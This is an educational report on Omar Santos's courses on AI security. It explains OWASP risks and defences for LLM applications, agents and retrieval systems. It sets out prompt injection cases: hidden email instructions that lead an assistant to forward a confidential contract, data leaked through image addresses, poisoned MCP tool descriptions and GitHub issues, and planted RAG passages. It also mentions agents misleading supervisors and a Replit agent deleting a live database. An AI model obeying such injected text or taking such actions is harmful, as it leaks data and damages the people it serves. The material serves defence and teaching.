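# Omar Santos's teaching and talks on AI red teaming and securing generative AI

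## Who Omar Santos is, what he teaches, and what he counts as AI security

Omar Santos is a Distinguished Engineer (a senior technical rank) at the networking company Cisco, and he teaches security professionals how to attack and defend software built on language models. He has worked at Cisco for more than 25 years and directs its AI security research, according to his Duke University profile. He belongs to Cisco's Product Security Incident Response Team, which receives reports of flaws in the company's products. According to Cisco, he has written more than 25 books and made 21 video courses. He and David LaBianca of Google co-chair the governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), through which technology companies share practices for deploying AI securely. The standards body OASIS Open launched the coalition in July 2024. Santos also co-founded the Red Team Village, according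 to his Cisco Press biography, and led it for several years. The village is a community within DEF CON, the yearly hacker conference, for people who test systems by attacking them. It organised a panel with the AI Village on AI in offensive security, which Santos moderated.

A few terms recur throughout his teaching. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives, usually the user's question preceded by the developer's instructions. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a company's email system, and take several steps towards a goal. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, so that a shop's chatbot, for example, can answer from this week's price list. AI red teaming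 means attacking an AI system as an adversary would, with permission, to find weaknesses its owner can fix. The practice comes from ordinary cybersecurity, where, as O'Reilly explains, a red team imitates the tactics a real adversary might use against computers and networks.

### The courses

Pearson publishes the courses, and O'Reilly carries most of them on its subscription platform for technical training. This report describes these paid courses using their published syllabi and descriptions, which list the topics but don't include what Santos says about them.

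The earliest and broadest is *AI Security and Responsible AI Practices* (2024), which Santos made with Petar Radanliev, his co-author on the book *Beyond the Algorithm*. Two of its eight lessons explain how AI works, and three cover security, including one on attackers who use AI. The other three cover privacy, ethics and legal compliance.

The Generative AI Security Conference, a recording of three talks that Santos hosted, followed two months later. According to O'Reilly's *Generative AI Security*, Qihong Shao of Cisco covered using AI to find risks in a network, and Joseph Muniz of Microsoft covered AI in security operations centres, where a company's analysts watch for attacks. Only Kojin Oshiba, co-founder of the startup Robust Intelligence, focused mainly on protecting generative AI. He described this as difficult because users can type almost anything into such a system and companies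 usually build on somebody else's complex model. He proposed combining automated red teaming with checks that run while the application is in use.

Of Santos's recorded courses, *Securing Generative AI* (2024) focuses most narrowly on defending generative AI systems. *Defending and Deploying AI* has a 2026 copyright and no stated month, but some of its material may be older. Three of its four parts have the same titles as courses Santos offers separately: *AI-Enabled Programming, Networking, and Cybersecurity*, *Securing Generative AI* and *Build Your Own AI Lab*. If the *Securing Generative AI* part is the same recording as the separate course, it dates from 2024.

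The two live trainings are undated, but the products they mention help date them. In *AI and LLM Cyber Risks and Mitigation*, Santos promises to discuss Bard, LLaMA2 and DALL-E 3, which points to 2023 or early 2024. Students need only curiosity, some basic computer science and an awareness of tools like ChatGPT. *AI Security and Red Teaming (Hacking with AI)* must be later, because its students work with coding agents such as Claude Code, released in 2025. They need a basic grasp of cybersecurity and networking, and they set up a practice environment called WebSploit Labs beforehand.

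| Course | Date | Format and length | Level or audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security and Responsible AI Practices* | March 2024 | Recorded, 4 h 55 min | Intermediate |
| *Generative AI Security Conference* | May 2024 | Recorded, three sessions | Security staff and managers, AI practitioners |
| *Securing Generative AI* | November 2024 | Recorded, 3 h 40 min | Intermediate |
| *Defending and Deploying AI* | 2026 (copyright) | Recorded, four parts | Beginner to intermediate |
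| *AI and LLM Cyber Risks and Mitigation* | None given | Live, four 45-minute segments | Developers, security staff, product managers, executives |
| *AI Security and Red Teaming* | None given | Live, three 50-minute segments | Security professionals, ethical hackers, developers, AI engineers |

### Vulnerabilities, exploitation, bugs and bias

In December 2023, before the first of the recorded courses came out, Santos called for clearer vocabulary in a post on Cisco's blog. He distinguished four terms that people tend to confuse when an AI system goes wrong. A security vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to cause harm, for instance by accessing data without authorisation or manipulating a model. Exploitation is the use of that weakness. A functional bug damages the model's performance or accuracy without necessarily posing a direct security threat. Such bugs range from a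 misspelled word in a generated image to lost data. Bias is systematic and unfair discrimination in the output, and it often comes from skewed training data or a flawed design.

Santos cares about the label mostly for practical reasons. It determines who in an organisation should work on a problem and affects how they fix it. A spelling mistake wouldn't justify retraining a model, but if an attacker has poisoned the training data, engineers have to clean the dataset and may have to retrain, which Santos describes as a last resort because of the time and computing it takes.

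Cisco's *Defining Artificial Intelligence Security Vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2024, similarly limits the term to exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. These three standard properties of information security mean, roughly, that secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with data or systems, and the service keeps running. Under Cisco's reporting rules, someone who finds such a weakness contacts Santos's incident response team. People report bias as an ethics concern and leaks of personal data through a separate privacy form.

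Under these definitions, a shop has a vulnerability if its chatbot shows one customer another customer's real record and somebody could make it do so again, because confidentiality has failed. If the chatbot invented the record, no data got out and the shop has a functional bug. A customer who sees a real record by accident hasn't exploited the vulnerability, but it still exists because the next customer could get the record on purpose. Cisco's definition is clearer about this case than its reporting routes are, because the incident fits both the vulnerability report and the privacy form.

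Whether a bug is exploitable depends heavily on what surrounds the model. A chatbot that misspells a word is close to Santos's own example of a bug, and in almost every setting the misspelling is only a bug. But if the chatbot misspells the web address where customers log in, and a fraudster has registered the misspelled version, the error sends customers to the fraudster's page. A tester who reads only the model's output could easily grade the two errors alike.

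Harmful advice from a manipulated chatbot is hard to classify. Suppose a user coaxes a chatbot, over twenty messages, into recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. Under Santos's 2023 wording, the chatbot has a vulnerability and the conversation exploits it, because a person manipulated the model and harm could follow. Under Cisco's 2024 wording, the classification depends on what "integrity" covers, since no secret leaked and the service kept running. If integrity covers only data and code, the incident response team could reasonably reject the report.

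The narrow reading has some precedent within Cisco. The company's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy* describes security as protecting sensitive data and computing resources from unauthorised access or attack, which leaves out how the model behaves. The *AI Security Overview* from the AI Exchange of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) defines security more widely, to include preventing people from manipulating a model's behaviour in unwanted ways. The wider reading seems better for AI models, because their behaviour is almost the entire product.

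If the chatbot recommends the same dose to a worried parent who asked an honest question, there is no adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) puts unintended harm under safety and malicious actors under security, so this case falls under safety. Misuse is harder to classify because, as the paper notes, the *International AI Safety Report* counts preventing malicious use as part of safety. Of Santos's four terms, only "functional bug" fits the parent's case, but that puts it in the same category as the misspelled word and badly understates how serious it is.

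### The five domains

In 2026 Santos returned to the problem of vocabulary in a paper with two Cisco colleagues, Jason Lish, the chief information security officer, and Larry Lidz, vice president of software security. His post on Cisco's blog about the paper begins with a board of directors asking for the company's "AI security strategy". The directors might want to know how the company protects its models from attack, or how it uses AI to catch intruders. They might be worried about staff pasting company data into outside AI services, what the company's chatbot tells people, regulators, or criminals who use AI. Santos, Lish and Lidz think this ambiguity costs money because companies compare products that do different jobs and leave gaps that nobody notices.

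They divide the field into five domains: securing AI, AI for security, AI governance, AI safety and responsible AI. They say each has its own threat actors and controls and, typically, its own owner in the organisation. The post leaves the definitions to the paper, but Cisco's other publications indicate roughly what the names cover.

Securing AI means protecting the AI systems themselves. Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* builds on a framework that Amy Chang introduced for the company in December 2025. It gives the framework's definition of "AI security", which is ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity across their lifecycle. AI for security, which has a separate heading on Cisco's AI security portal, means using AI to protect a company's network. AI safety, in the framework's wording, is about helping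 AI systems to behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values.

The other two are vaguer. AI governance presumably covers internal rules on who may use which AI service, as well as the board's question about regulators. Responsible AI is Cisco's name for its six principles of transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy, security and reliability.

The first two domains are easy to tell apart, but the other three are much harder to separate. Cisco treats its responsible AI principles as the foundation of its governance framework, so a company that copied Cisco would struggle to say where responsible AI stops and governance starts. Fairness and transparency appear in both Cisco's definition of safety and its responsible AI principles. Santos, Lish and Lidz call the domains "intentionally distinct" but acknowledge that they depend on one another, and they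 invite companies to adapt the scheme.

Some of Santos's courses and events mix these domains under one title. Two of the three talks at his Generative AI Security Conference were about using AI for security rather than securing AI. His course with Radanliev covers ethics and law as well as securing AI. In his live red teaming course, students use AI coding agents to help them attack AI systems.

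### Where prompt injection belongs

A reader commented on the 2026 post to ask where preventing prompt injection belongs, and who decides when a governance policy conflicts with an AI security tool. Neither question has a reply. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's, and it is among the first attacks Santos teaches.

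Prompt injection falls under securing AI if problems are classified by their cause, because the attack exploits a weakness in the AI system. Santos classed it this way in 2023, when he listed it beside data poisoning and model stealing and described it as one way for an adversary to gain a first foothold. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) classes it as a runtime manipulation, separate from content safety failures such as harmful or deceptive outputs.

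The effects of an attack can make a security problem look like a different kind of problem. Suppose an agent that handles a company's support email receives a message with an instruction hidden in white text. If the instruction makes the agent forward customer records to a stranger, the security team will take on the incident at once. If it makes the agent tell the next customer something dangerous, the complaint will probably go to whoever is responsible for AI safety, because the visible damage is a harmful output. That person can add a filter for dangerous answers and close the ticket, but the agent will still obey instructions in strangers' email. The company might also buy a second model to screen incoming messages, which would look like AI for security. Santos predicted in 2023 that AI systems would need other AI models to monitor them.

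So the domains are more useful for dividing up jobs than for classifying incidents. For prompt injection, it makes sense to assign ownership by cause, because the people who run the email agent can restrict what it reads and what it may send. Another remark in the comments supports this by placing most AI risk outside the model, in the layers where a company connects the model to data and tools. In the email example, the hidden text could do little damage if the agent couldn't forward records.

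Chang's framework avoids the dispute by putting security and safety into one taxonomy. Cisco revised the taxonomy after nine months to account for agents, as its *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains. A company using a shared taxonomy still has to decide which team must act. In October 2026, TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* described AI risk as having no clear owner, so chief information security officers could be blamed for incidents they had no power to prevent.

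## The threats to language model applications that he teaches

Santos builds most of *Securing Generative AI*, his recorded course of November 2024, around the first OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Lessons 2 to 5 cover the ten risks in OWASP's order, and Lesson 5 ends with an item on red teaming. To make the list, OWASP (2023) assembled nearly 500 experts, who wrote up 43 possible threats and voted until ten remained. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM update bridges the gap* (2023) reported that version 1.1, from October 2023, added detail but kept the ten risks of version 1.0.

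Several headings in Santos's syllabus repeat OWASP's advice almost word for word, such as the one on enforcing privilege control over a model's access to backend systems. OWASP's document is therefore a good guide to the lessons' topics, but not to what Santos says about them.

### The ten risks

Lesson 2 covers prompt injection and insecure output handling. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in a web page, file or email that the model later reads for someone else. Insecure output handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, so that a browser or database may run text an attacker has influenced.

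Lesson 3 starts with training data poisoning, in which an attacker plants errors, biases or hidden behaviour in a model by tampering with the data used to train or adapt it. In model denial of service, an attacker sends requests that use enough computing power to slow the service for other users or greatly increase the owner's bill. Supply chain vulnerabilities come from third-party components, such as an outdated software library or a tampered model from Hugging Face, a public model repository.

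Lesson 4 covers three risks. Sensitive information disclosure occurs when a model reveals confidential data in its answers. Insecure plugin design occurs when an add-on that connects a model to other programs accepts whatever the model sends, even a raw database command, without checking the text or who made the request. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.

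Lesson 5 covers overreliance, which is trusting a model's output without checking it. In one of OWASP's examples, a model recommends a code library that doesn't exist, and a developer ends up installing a malicious package. Model theft is copying a proprietary model by stealing its files or by collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation.

The list mixes attacks with design mistakes and a human habit, overreliance. It also shows little of how an attacker gets from one weakness to the next. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques used against AI systems, helps here because it groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage. *Reduce the Risk of AI Investments with Cisco AI Defense*, by Santos's Cisco colleagues O'Brien and Colmere (2025), puts the OWASP risks on one slide with fourteen such stages, from reconnaissance to exfiltration (getting the data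 out) and impact.

The course also covers a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by when they happen in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This helps a company decide which attacks to worry about. For example, anyone with a customer account can try to copy a model from its answers, but poisoning requires influence over the training data. The taxonomy also covers other AI systems, such as image classifiers that an attacker fools with a slightly altered picture.

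### One email, three risks

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant can read the mailbox, open the employee's files and send messages, and it shows its summaries on an internal web page. One email comes from an attacker and contains instructions in text too small to notice. The model reads them with everything else and follows them, finding a confidential contract and forwarding it to the attacker. It also copies code from the email into its summary, and the browser runs that code when the employee opens the page.

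In indirect prompt injection, a language model treats a stranger's text, such as an email, as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them. Labelling the email as outside content makes this less likely, but OWASP warned in 2023 that nothing inside the model reliably prevents it.

The model could forward the contract only because of excessive agency. Summarising email doesn't require a function for sending it, or access to the employee's files. In OWASP's 2023 version of this example, the hijacked assistant sends spam. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, it searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. OWASP offers a fix for each cause of excessive agency. The developer can choose a mail tool that only reads (less functionality), connect to the mail service with read-only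 access (fewer permissions), or require the user to press "send" on every message (less autonomy). The first two would have stopped the contract from leaving by email, and so would the third if the employee had looked at the message before sending it.

The code in the summary is an example of insecure output handling. The flaw is in the web page, which should have converted the model's output into a form that the browser displays but doesn't run.

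One email caused all three problems here, but each can occur without the others. A model could send the wrong file to the wrong person by mistake, and OWASP would still call that excessive agency, because the term covers damaging actions regardless of why the model went wrong. An assistant that can't send anything can still leak data through its output. OWASP describes a web page with instructions that make the model add an image to its answer. The image's address contains a summary of the conversation, so when the user's browser loads the image, it sends the private text to the attacker's server. To prevent this, the page that displays the answer would have to block images from unknown addresses.

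### The defences in the syllabus

ChatML is a format from OpenAI for sending a conversation to a model. Markers around each message label it as coming from the developer, the user or the model. A stranger's email comes from none of these, so the developer also has to mark it as outside content. In the description of his earlier live training, Santos promises that ChatML will reduce the risk of indirect injection. It can't eliminate the risk, because the labels are only more input for the model to interpret. A well-trained model gives less weight to instructions in outside content, but no separate program forces it to.

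Limiting the model's privileges restricts what it can do in the backend systems, which are the databases, mail servers and other programs behind an application. In one of OWASP's examples, an assistant that recommends products can read the products table in a shop's database but can't change that table or open any other. The database itself enforces this limit, so it holds even if an attacker gets the model to ignore a rule in its prompt.

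The syllabus applies the same idea to API tokens, the secret strings a program uses to prove it may access another service. OWASP advises giving the model its own tokens, with separate permissions for plugins, data and individual functions, so that a token for reading mail can't be used to send it. It also warns against connecting an assistant to everybody's files through one powerful account, and recommends that the assistant act with the rights of the user it is serving. That prevents one employee from reaching another's documents, but it wouldn't have protected the contract. The employee is allowed to read the contract and send email, so the assistant needs narrower access than the employee has.

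The syllabus covers insecure output handling using the OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a catalogue of security requirements for ordinary web applications. Web developers have long had to distrust what users type into forms, and OWASP advises treating the model as another such user. Validation rejects output in the wrong format, such as a database command where the application expected a date. Encoding replaces characters that a browser would read as code with equivalents that it only displays.

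Santos's live training also teaches developers to ask for the user's approval before critical actions. OWASP called for human approval of all actions in its 2023 entry on excessive agency, but in the 2025 entry it calls for approval only of high-impact ones. The change seems sensible, since people who must approve everything will probably stop reading what they approve.

### How well marking and filtering hold up

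Researchers used to test these defences mostly with fixed attacks written in advance. The defences do much worse against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works.

*MINE* (2026) includes a test of this kind on question answering with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The attacker planted two passages in a document, both written to match its topic. Two of the defences closely resemble ChatML, which was not in the test. They add reminders or instructions to the prompt and depend on the model to follow them. They let through 61% and 80% of the attacks, and over 97% when the documents were long. Two other defences let through few attacks, but mainly because they removed text that the model needed, and the share of correct answers fell below 10%. The paper's own filter, which removes suspicious passages, did best. It let through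 about 5% of attacks, but 23% in long documents.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the weakest. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which a stranger sending an email usually can't. Even so, a 0.5% rate means one success in every 200 attempts, and email costs almost nothing to send. Attackers can also have a model do this work. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that defending models resisted less as the attacking model became more capable.

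How well filters work depends on what they have to recognise. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker used direct injection to try to make chatbots disclose protected information. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, although the strongest lasted about 250 rounds of attack. An output filter prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result may not carry over to the email assistant, because its filter would have to distinguish forbidden forwarded emails from legitimate ones, and both might contain the same contract.

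*AutoDojo* (2026) compared ten defences for agents, including prompts, filters and controls on the surrounding system. Five stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Adaptive attacks got through all five except Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy on what the agent may do.

Another test of Progent gave similar results. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%. Without a defence, the rate was 58% for an agent working in the messaging service Slack and 19% for one doing banking tasks. By contrast, adaptive attacks in earlier research had raised success rates from near zero to over 90% against defences that work through the model's own input. The paper describes the comparison as suggestive but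 not conclusive, because the test included only one handwritten adaptive attack.

Still, limits on privilege will probably last longer. An attacker can keep rewording an email until the model obeys it, but the wording has no effect on a permission check in ordinary software.

This protection doesn't cover the permissions the assistant needs to do its job. If the employee wants the assistant to answer email as well as summarise it, the assistant needs permission to send, and an attacker can try to misuse that permission. The developer could then restrict replies to known addresses or block attachments, but each restriction would make the assistant a little less useful.

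### How the list has changed

OWASP (2024) announced its second list on 19 November 2024, the same month Santos's course came out, so the course was out of date almost immediately. Santos's (2025) Coursera edition still covers the ten risks from 2023. OWASP published a third list in August 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the risks in order.

| Risk in the 2023 list | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
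|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insecure output handling (later "improper output handling") | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Training data poisoning (later "data and model poisoning") | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model denial of service (later "unbounded consumption") | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | No entry | No entry |
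| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Overreliance (later "misinformation") | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Model theft | 10 | No entry | No entry |
| System prompt leakage (apparently "hidden context exposure" in 2026) | No entry | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | No entry | 8 | 9 |

Practitioners requested both of the entries added in 2025. System prompt leakage is the exposure of the developer's hidden instructions, which many companies had wrongly assumed would stay secret. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect retrieval-augmented generation, which Santos's course already covered in its own lesson.

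OWASP's 2025 list still covers the dropped risks under other names. Its entry on excessive agency covers plugins as "extensions" and includes advice on checking inputs and testing code that the 2023 list gave under insecure plugin design. The entry on unbounded consumption covers denial of service, along with unexpected costs and the copying of a model through heavy querying, which used to come under model theft.

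A student of the 2024 course would therefore recognise most of the current list but might misjudge its priorities. Lesson 2 has two items on insecure output handling, which is now last on the list, and Lesson 4 has one item on excessive agency, which is now third. The rise of excessive agency is well founded. The 2026 edition was the first to weigh experts' votes against a large body of incidents, according to its announcement (OWASP, 2026). In that announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that votes and incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

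They disagreed about prompt injection. It wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injection, so few clear cases reach the public databases. Some cases may also be classified as something else. If a hijacked email assistant leaked a contract, for example, the company could easily record the incident as a data leak. OWASP now advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

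### What agents add

*AI Security and Red Teaming*, the newer of Santos's live trainings, still covers the OWASP list for language models and adds the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP released the agentic list in December 2025, so the current syllabus dates from then or later.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes a real incident for most of its ten entries. Several entries extend risks from the older lists. Agent goal hijack is roughly prompt injection against a model that can act. The example is EchoLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. Tool misuse and the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges overlap heavily with excessive agency. The entries on the agentic supply chain and on unexpected code execution also have clear predecessors.

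Other entries depend on features that a simple chatbot lacks. An agent with long-term memory can store text from an attacker's email and act on it weeks later, after the email is gone. Agents that work together can receive forged messages that appear to come from one another, and one agent's error can spread through a chain of automated steps. Agents can also mislead their human supervisors with confident explanations, which weakens human approval as a defence. The last entry, rogue agents, doesn't require an attacker. The example is an agent from the coding platform Replit that deleted a customer's live database in 2025.

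The training teaches MAESTRO, a threat modelling framework that Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, as a way to find such problems in a particular system. Threat modelling means working out in advance what could go wrong and who might cause it. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data, through the software that runs the agent, to the other agents and services it deals with. The analyst looks for threats in each layer, then for attacks that cross layers. For instance, the poisoned email enters as data, takes control of the model and does its damage through a connected service, whereas a ranked list encourages a team to consider these one at a time.

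Two items in the training cover attacks on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools and gives the model a written description of each. A malicious server can put instructions in a description, so the injection reaches the model before it uses the tool. Even a server that works as designed can pass on text that an attacker wrote. Researchers at the company Invariant Labs showed this in 2025 by planting instructions in a public bug report on GitHub, where programmers store code. An agent that read the report through GitHub's MCP server used its owner's access to copy information from private projects to a public one.

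Both that agent and the email assistant were confused deputies, which are programs tricked into using their legitimate privileges for someone who lacks them. OWASP used the term for indirect injection in 2023, but Santos lists it as a separate attack technique, and it becomes harder to prevent when several agents are involved. Suppose the company now limits the email assistant to reading mail, but the assistant can still request that a second agent find and share documents. The attacker's email makes the assistant request that the contract be sent to an outside address, and the second agent complies because the assistant has permission to make requests. Each agent has stayed within its own permissions. To stop the transfer, the file-sharing system would need a rule about the action itself, such as refusing to send confidential files outside the company unless the employee confirms it.

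## How he teaches people to protect retrieval-augmented generation

Santos ends *Securing Generative AI* with a lesson on protecting retrieval-augmented generation. It covers orchestration libraries (which connect the parts of such a system), embedding models, vector databases, and monitoring and incident response. Santos had already published work on most of these topics. His post *Securing the LLM Stack* appeared on Cisco's blog in March 2024. Cisco's *Securing Vector Databases*, a white paper he wrote with his colleagues Akram Sheriff and Mustafa Kadioglu, followed in July.

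### How the system finds a document

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, so that similar texts have similar numbers. In his post on Cisco's blog, Santos converts the phrase "Example from Omar for this blog" into an embedding using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model. The embedding has 1,536 numbers, starting with 0.051, 0.005 and −0.061.

A vector database stores embeddings and finds those closest to a query. A company's software cuts its documents into passages, uses a model to embed each one and stores the results. When an employee asks a question, the same model embeds it and the database returns the nearest passages. An orchestration library such as LangChain or LlamaIndex puts those passages into the prompt, and the language model answers from them. This kind of search can find a page on "reimbursement of accommodation" for someone who asks how to claim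 back a hotel room, although the two share no important words.

### Choosing the documents and the embedding model

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from internal documents, including a page with its cleaning supplier's bank details. The company first has to decide which documents to include. On Cisco's blog, Santos advises removing duplicates and irrelevant text, validating and sanitising the rest, and anonymising personal data where possible. The security specialists Chibueze and Goriola describe similar work for a manufacturer in *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems in the Cloud*. They scanned incoming documents with a classification service, then redacted the sensitive ones or sent them to a person for review.

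These checks wouldn't catch a well-written lie. If a fraudster got a page with a false account number for the supplier into the collection, the page would pass because it contains no personal data or malicious code.

The embedding model usually comes from a third party, which brings supply chain risks. Santos recommends widely used models that the community has vetted, with strong access controls. He also wants companies to keep an AI bill of materials, which describes a model's architecture, intended uses and training datasets, much as a software bill of materials lists a program's components, including third-party code. If someone discovers a flaw in an embedding model, the company can look up which of its applications use it. The list doesn't stop an attack, and it's only useful if someone keeps it current. Replacing the model also means embedding every document again, because numbers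 from different models aren't comparable.

### What a thief could read

In Cisco's white paper, Santos and his co-authors warn of outsiders who break into the vector database, employees who misuse their access, and attackers who flood it with queries. They recommend multi-factor authentication, role-based access, audit logs, rate limits, timely patching and encryption, and note that some vector databases don't support encryption. They also say that teams often skip the basics while experimenting and then put the same system into production. Santos's live training on building these systems, Pearson's *RAG and AI Applications for Cybersecurity and Networking Professionals*, could encourage that habit. Its schedule has no item on securing what students build, though it lists a separate training on that as a recommended follow-up.

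Companies may neglect to protect embeddings because people can't read them. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested whether software could recover the original text from them. They assumed an attacker who has stolen the embeddings but not the text and can use the embedding model that produced them. One trained model guesses the text. The software then embeds that guess and compares it with the stolen embedding, and another model uses the difference to correct the wording, up to five times.

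Elaasar and Lopes tested this attack on 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. With text-embedding-3-small, the model in Santos's example, the attack exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces. Training the attack for this model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards.

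The health figure probably overstates the danger to real records. The texts were requests to a chatbot, and common openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. Passages in a real system are also usually much longer than 80 characters. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, so their results don't show whether a thief could read the supplier's account number.

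Access control and encryption would have stopped this attack if they had kept the embeddings and the keys away from the attacker. Choosing a well-known embedding model wouldn't have helped, since text-embedding-3-small is well known and the attack recovered more text from it than from the other two models tested. Rate limits on the company's database wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker queries the embedding model instead.

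Santos and his co-authors barely discuss this danger. Cisco's white paper mentions "inverse lookup" attacks once, in a passage on graph embeddings. Santos also warned of leaks from embedding models in a 2024 live stream with Cisco DevNet, but according to his summary, he meant models trained on private data. Elaasar and Lopes recommend controlling access to embeddings according to how sensitive the original text is, which seems safer.

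### Searching encrypted data

Ordinary encryption protects embeddings stored on a disk or crossing a network, but the database normally has to decrypt them to search them. Cisco's white paper covers several methods for searching embeddings without decrypting them.

With searchable encryption, the application encrypts the query before sending it. The database looks for matches in a special index without decrypting anything, and only the application has the keys to read the results. This protects the documents from the database's operator and from anyone who steals its contents. The white paper's steps are for looking up encrypted fields, but a vector database has to rank passages by similarity. Santos and his co-authors write that searchable encryption works for embeddings too, but they don't explain how.

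Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. If the server adds encrypted versions of 3 and 4, the owner can decrypt the result and get 7, without revealing any of these numbers to the server. Partially homomorphic schemes can only add or only multiply, but comparing an encrypted question with an encrypted document requires both. Somewhat homomorphic schemes can do both, but each operation adds noise, and too much noise makes the result impossible to decrypt. Fully homomorphic encryption, which dates from Craig Gentry's work in 2009, reduces the noise between operations, allowing an unlimited number of them. Santos and his co-authors warn that it is slow, and that homomorphic systems require expertise in cryptography and a lot of computing power.

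Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations compute a joint result without showing one another their data. For example, three hospitals could count how many patients had reacted badly to a drug, and each would learn only the total. Cisco's white paper suggests it for training models on combined data, a different task from searching one company's documents. The parties often have to exchange a lot of data, which can slow the computation, and Santos and his co-authors say efficient large-scale versions are hard to build.

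Encryption gives little protection once the text reaches the language model. In the white paper's example of searchable encryption, the application decrypts the results and shows them to the user. In retrieval-augmented generation, it would also put them into the prompt, where a hijacked model could leak them. The application would also encrypt and decrypt the fraudster's page like any other, without checking whether it's true. Homomorphic encryption could in principle keep text encrypted while a model works on it, a use the white paper mentions. But the paper's warnings about speed apply especially to large language models, which already need a great deal of computing power.

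### One question and three documents

An employee in accounts asks the assistant which bank account to use for the cleaning supplier. The collection contains the genuine page, the fraudster's page and a directors-only memo about replacing the supplier. Real embeddings are much longer, but two invented numbers for each text are enough for this example.

The database ranks documents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. These embeddings all have length 1, so you can calculate their similarity by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The question's embedding is (1, 0).

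| Document | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine page | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Fraudster's page | (0.96, 0.28) | 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96 |
| Directors' memo | (0.936, 0.352) | 1 × 0.936 + 0 × 0.352 = 0.936 |

If the assistant fetches the top two documents, it gets the fraudster's page and the memo. A fraudster can score this high by guessing the question and writing the page to match it.

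Suppose the database searches only the documents the employee is allowed to read. The assistant then gets the fraudster's page and the genuine one, but not the memo. If the database instead searches everything and removes the memo afterwards, only the fraudster's page remains, and the model never receives the right account number. Both methods keep the memo secret, but neither removes the false page. Removing only the false page would let the assistant fetch the memo along with the genuine page. Access control and protection against poisoning are therefore separate tasks.

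Cisco's white paper gives administrator, data scientist and analyst as example roles, all of which work with the database directly. The employee in accounts reaches it only through the assistant, so the assistant should search with that employee's rights, in line with OWASP's advice. Chibueze and Goriola enforced such limits by keeping separate indexes for different roles, which restricted a technician's search to documents relevant to that job but made the system more complex.

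### Catching planted passages

Cisco's white paper recommends validating input to prevent poisoning and using anomaly detection to spot unusual patterns. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested detectors that look for such patterns in the search results. They planted passages supporting wrong answers to 100 questions from each of two standard collections, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For each question, the system fetched the five closest passages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024.

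On HotpotQA, the wrong answer appeared in 17 of 100 replies with no planted passages, 60 with one planted passage per question and 96 with five. The results for a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, were about as bad, at 57 with one planted passage and 95 with five. Some replies mentioned the wrong answer without endorsing it. Another language model classified 35 of the small model's 100 replies with one planted passage as clearly endorsing the wrong answer.

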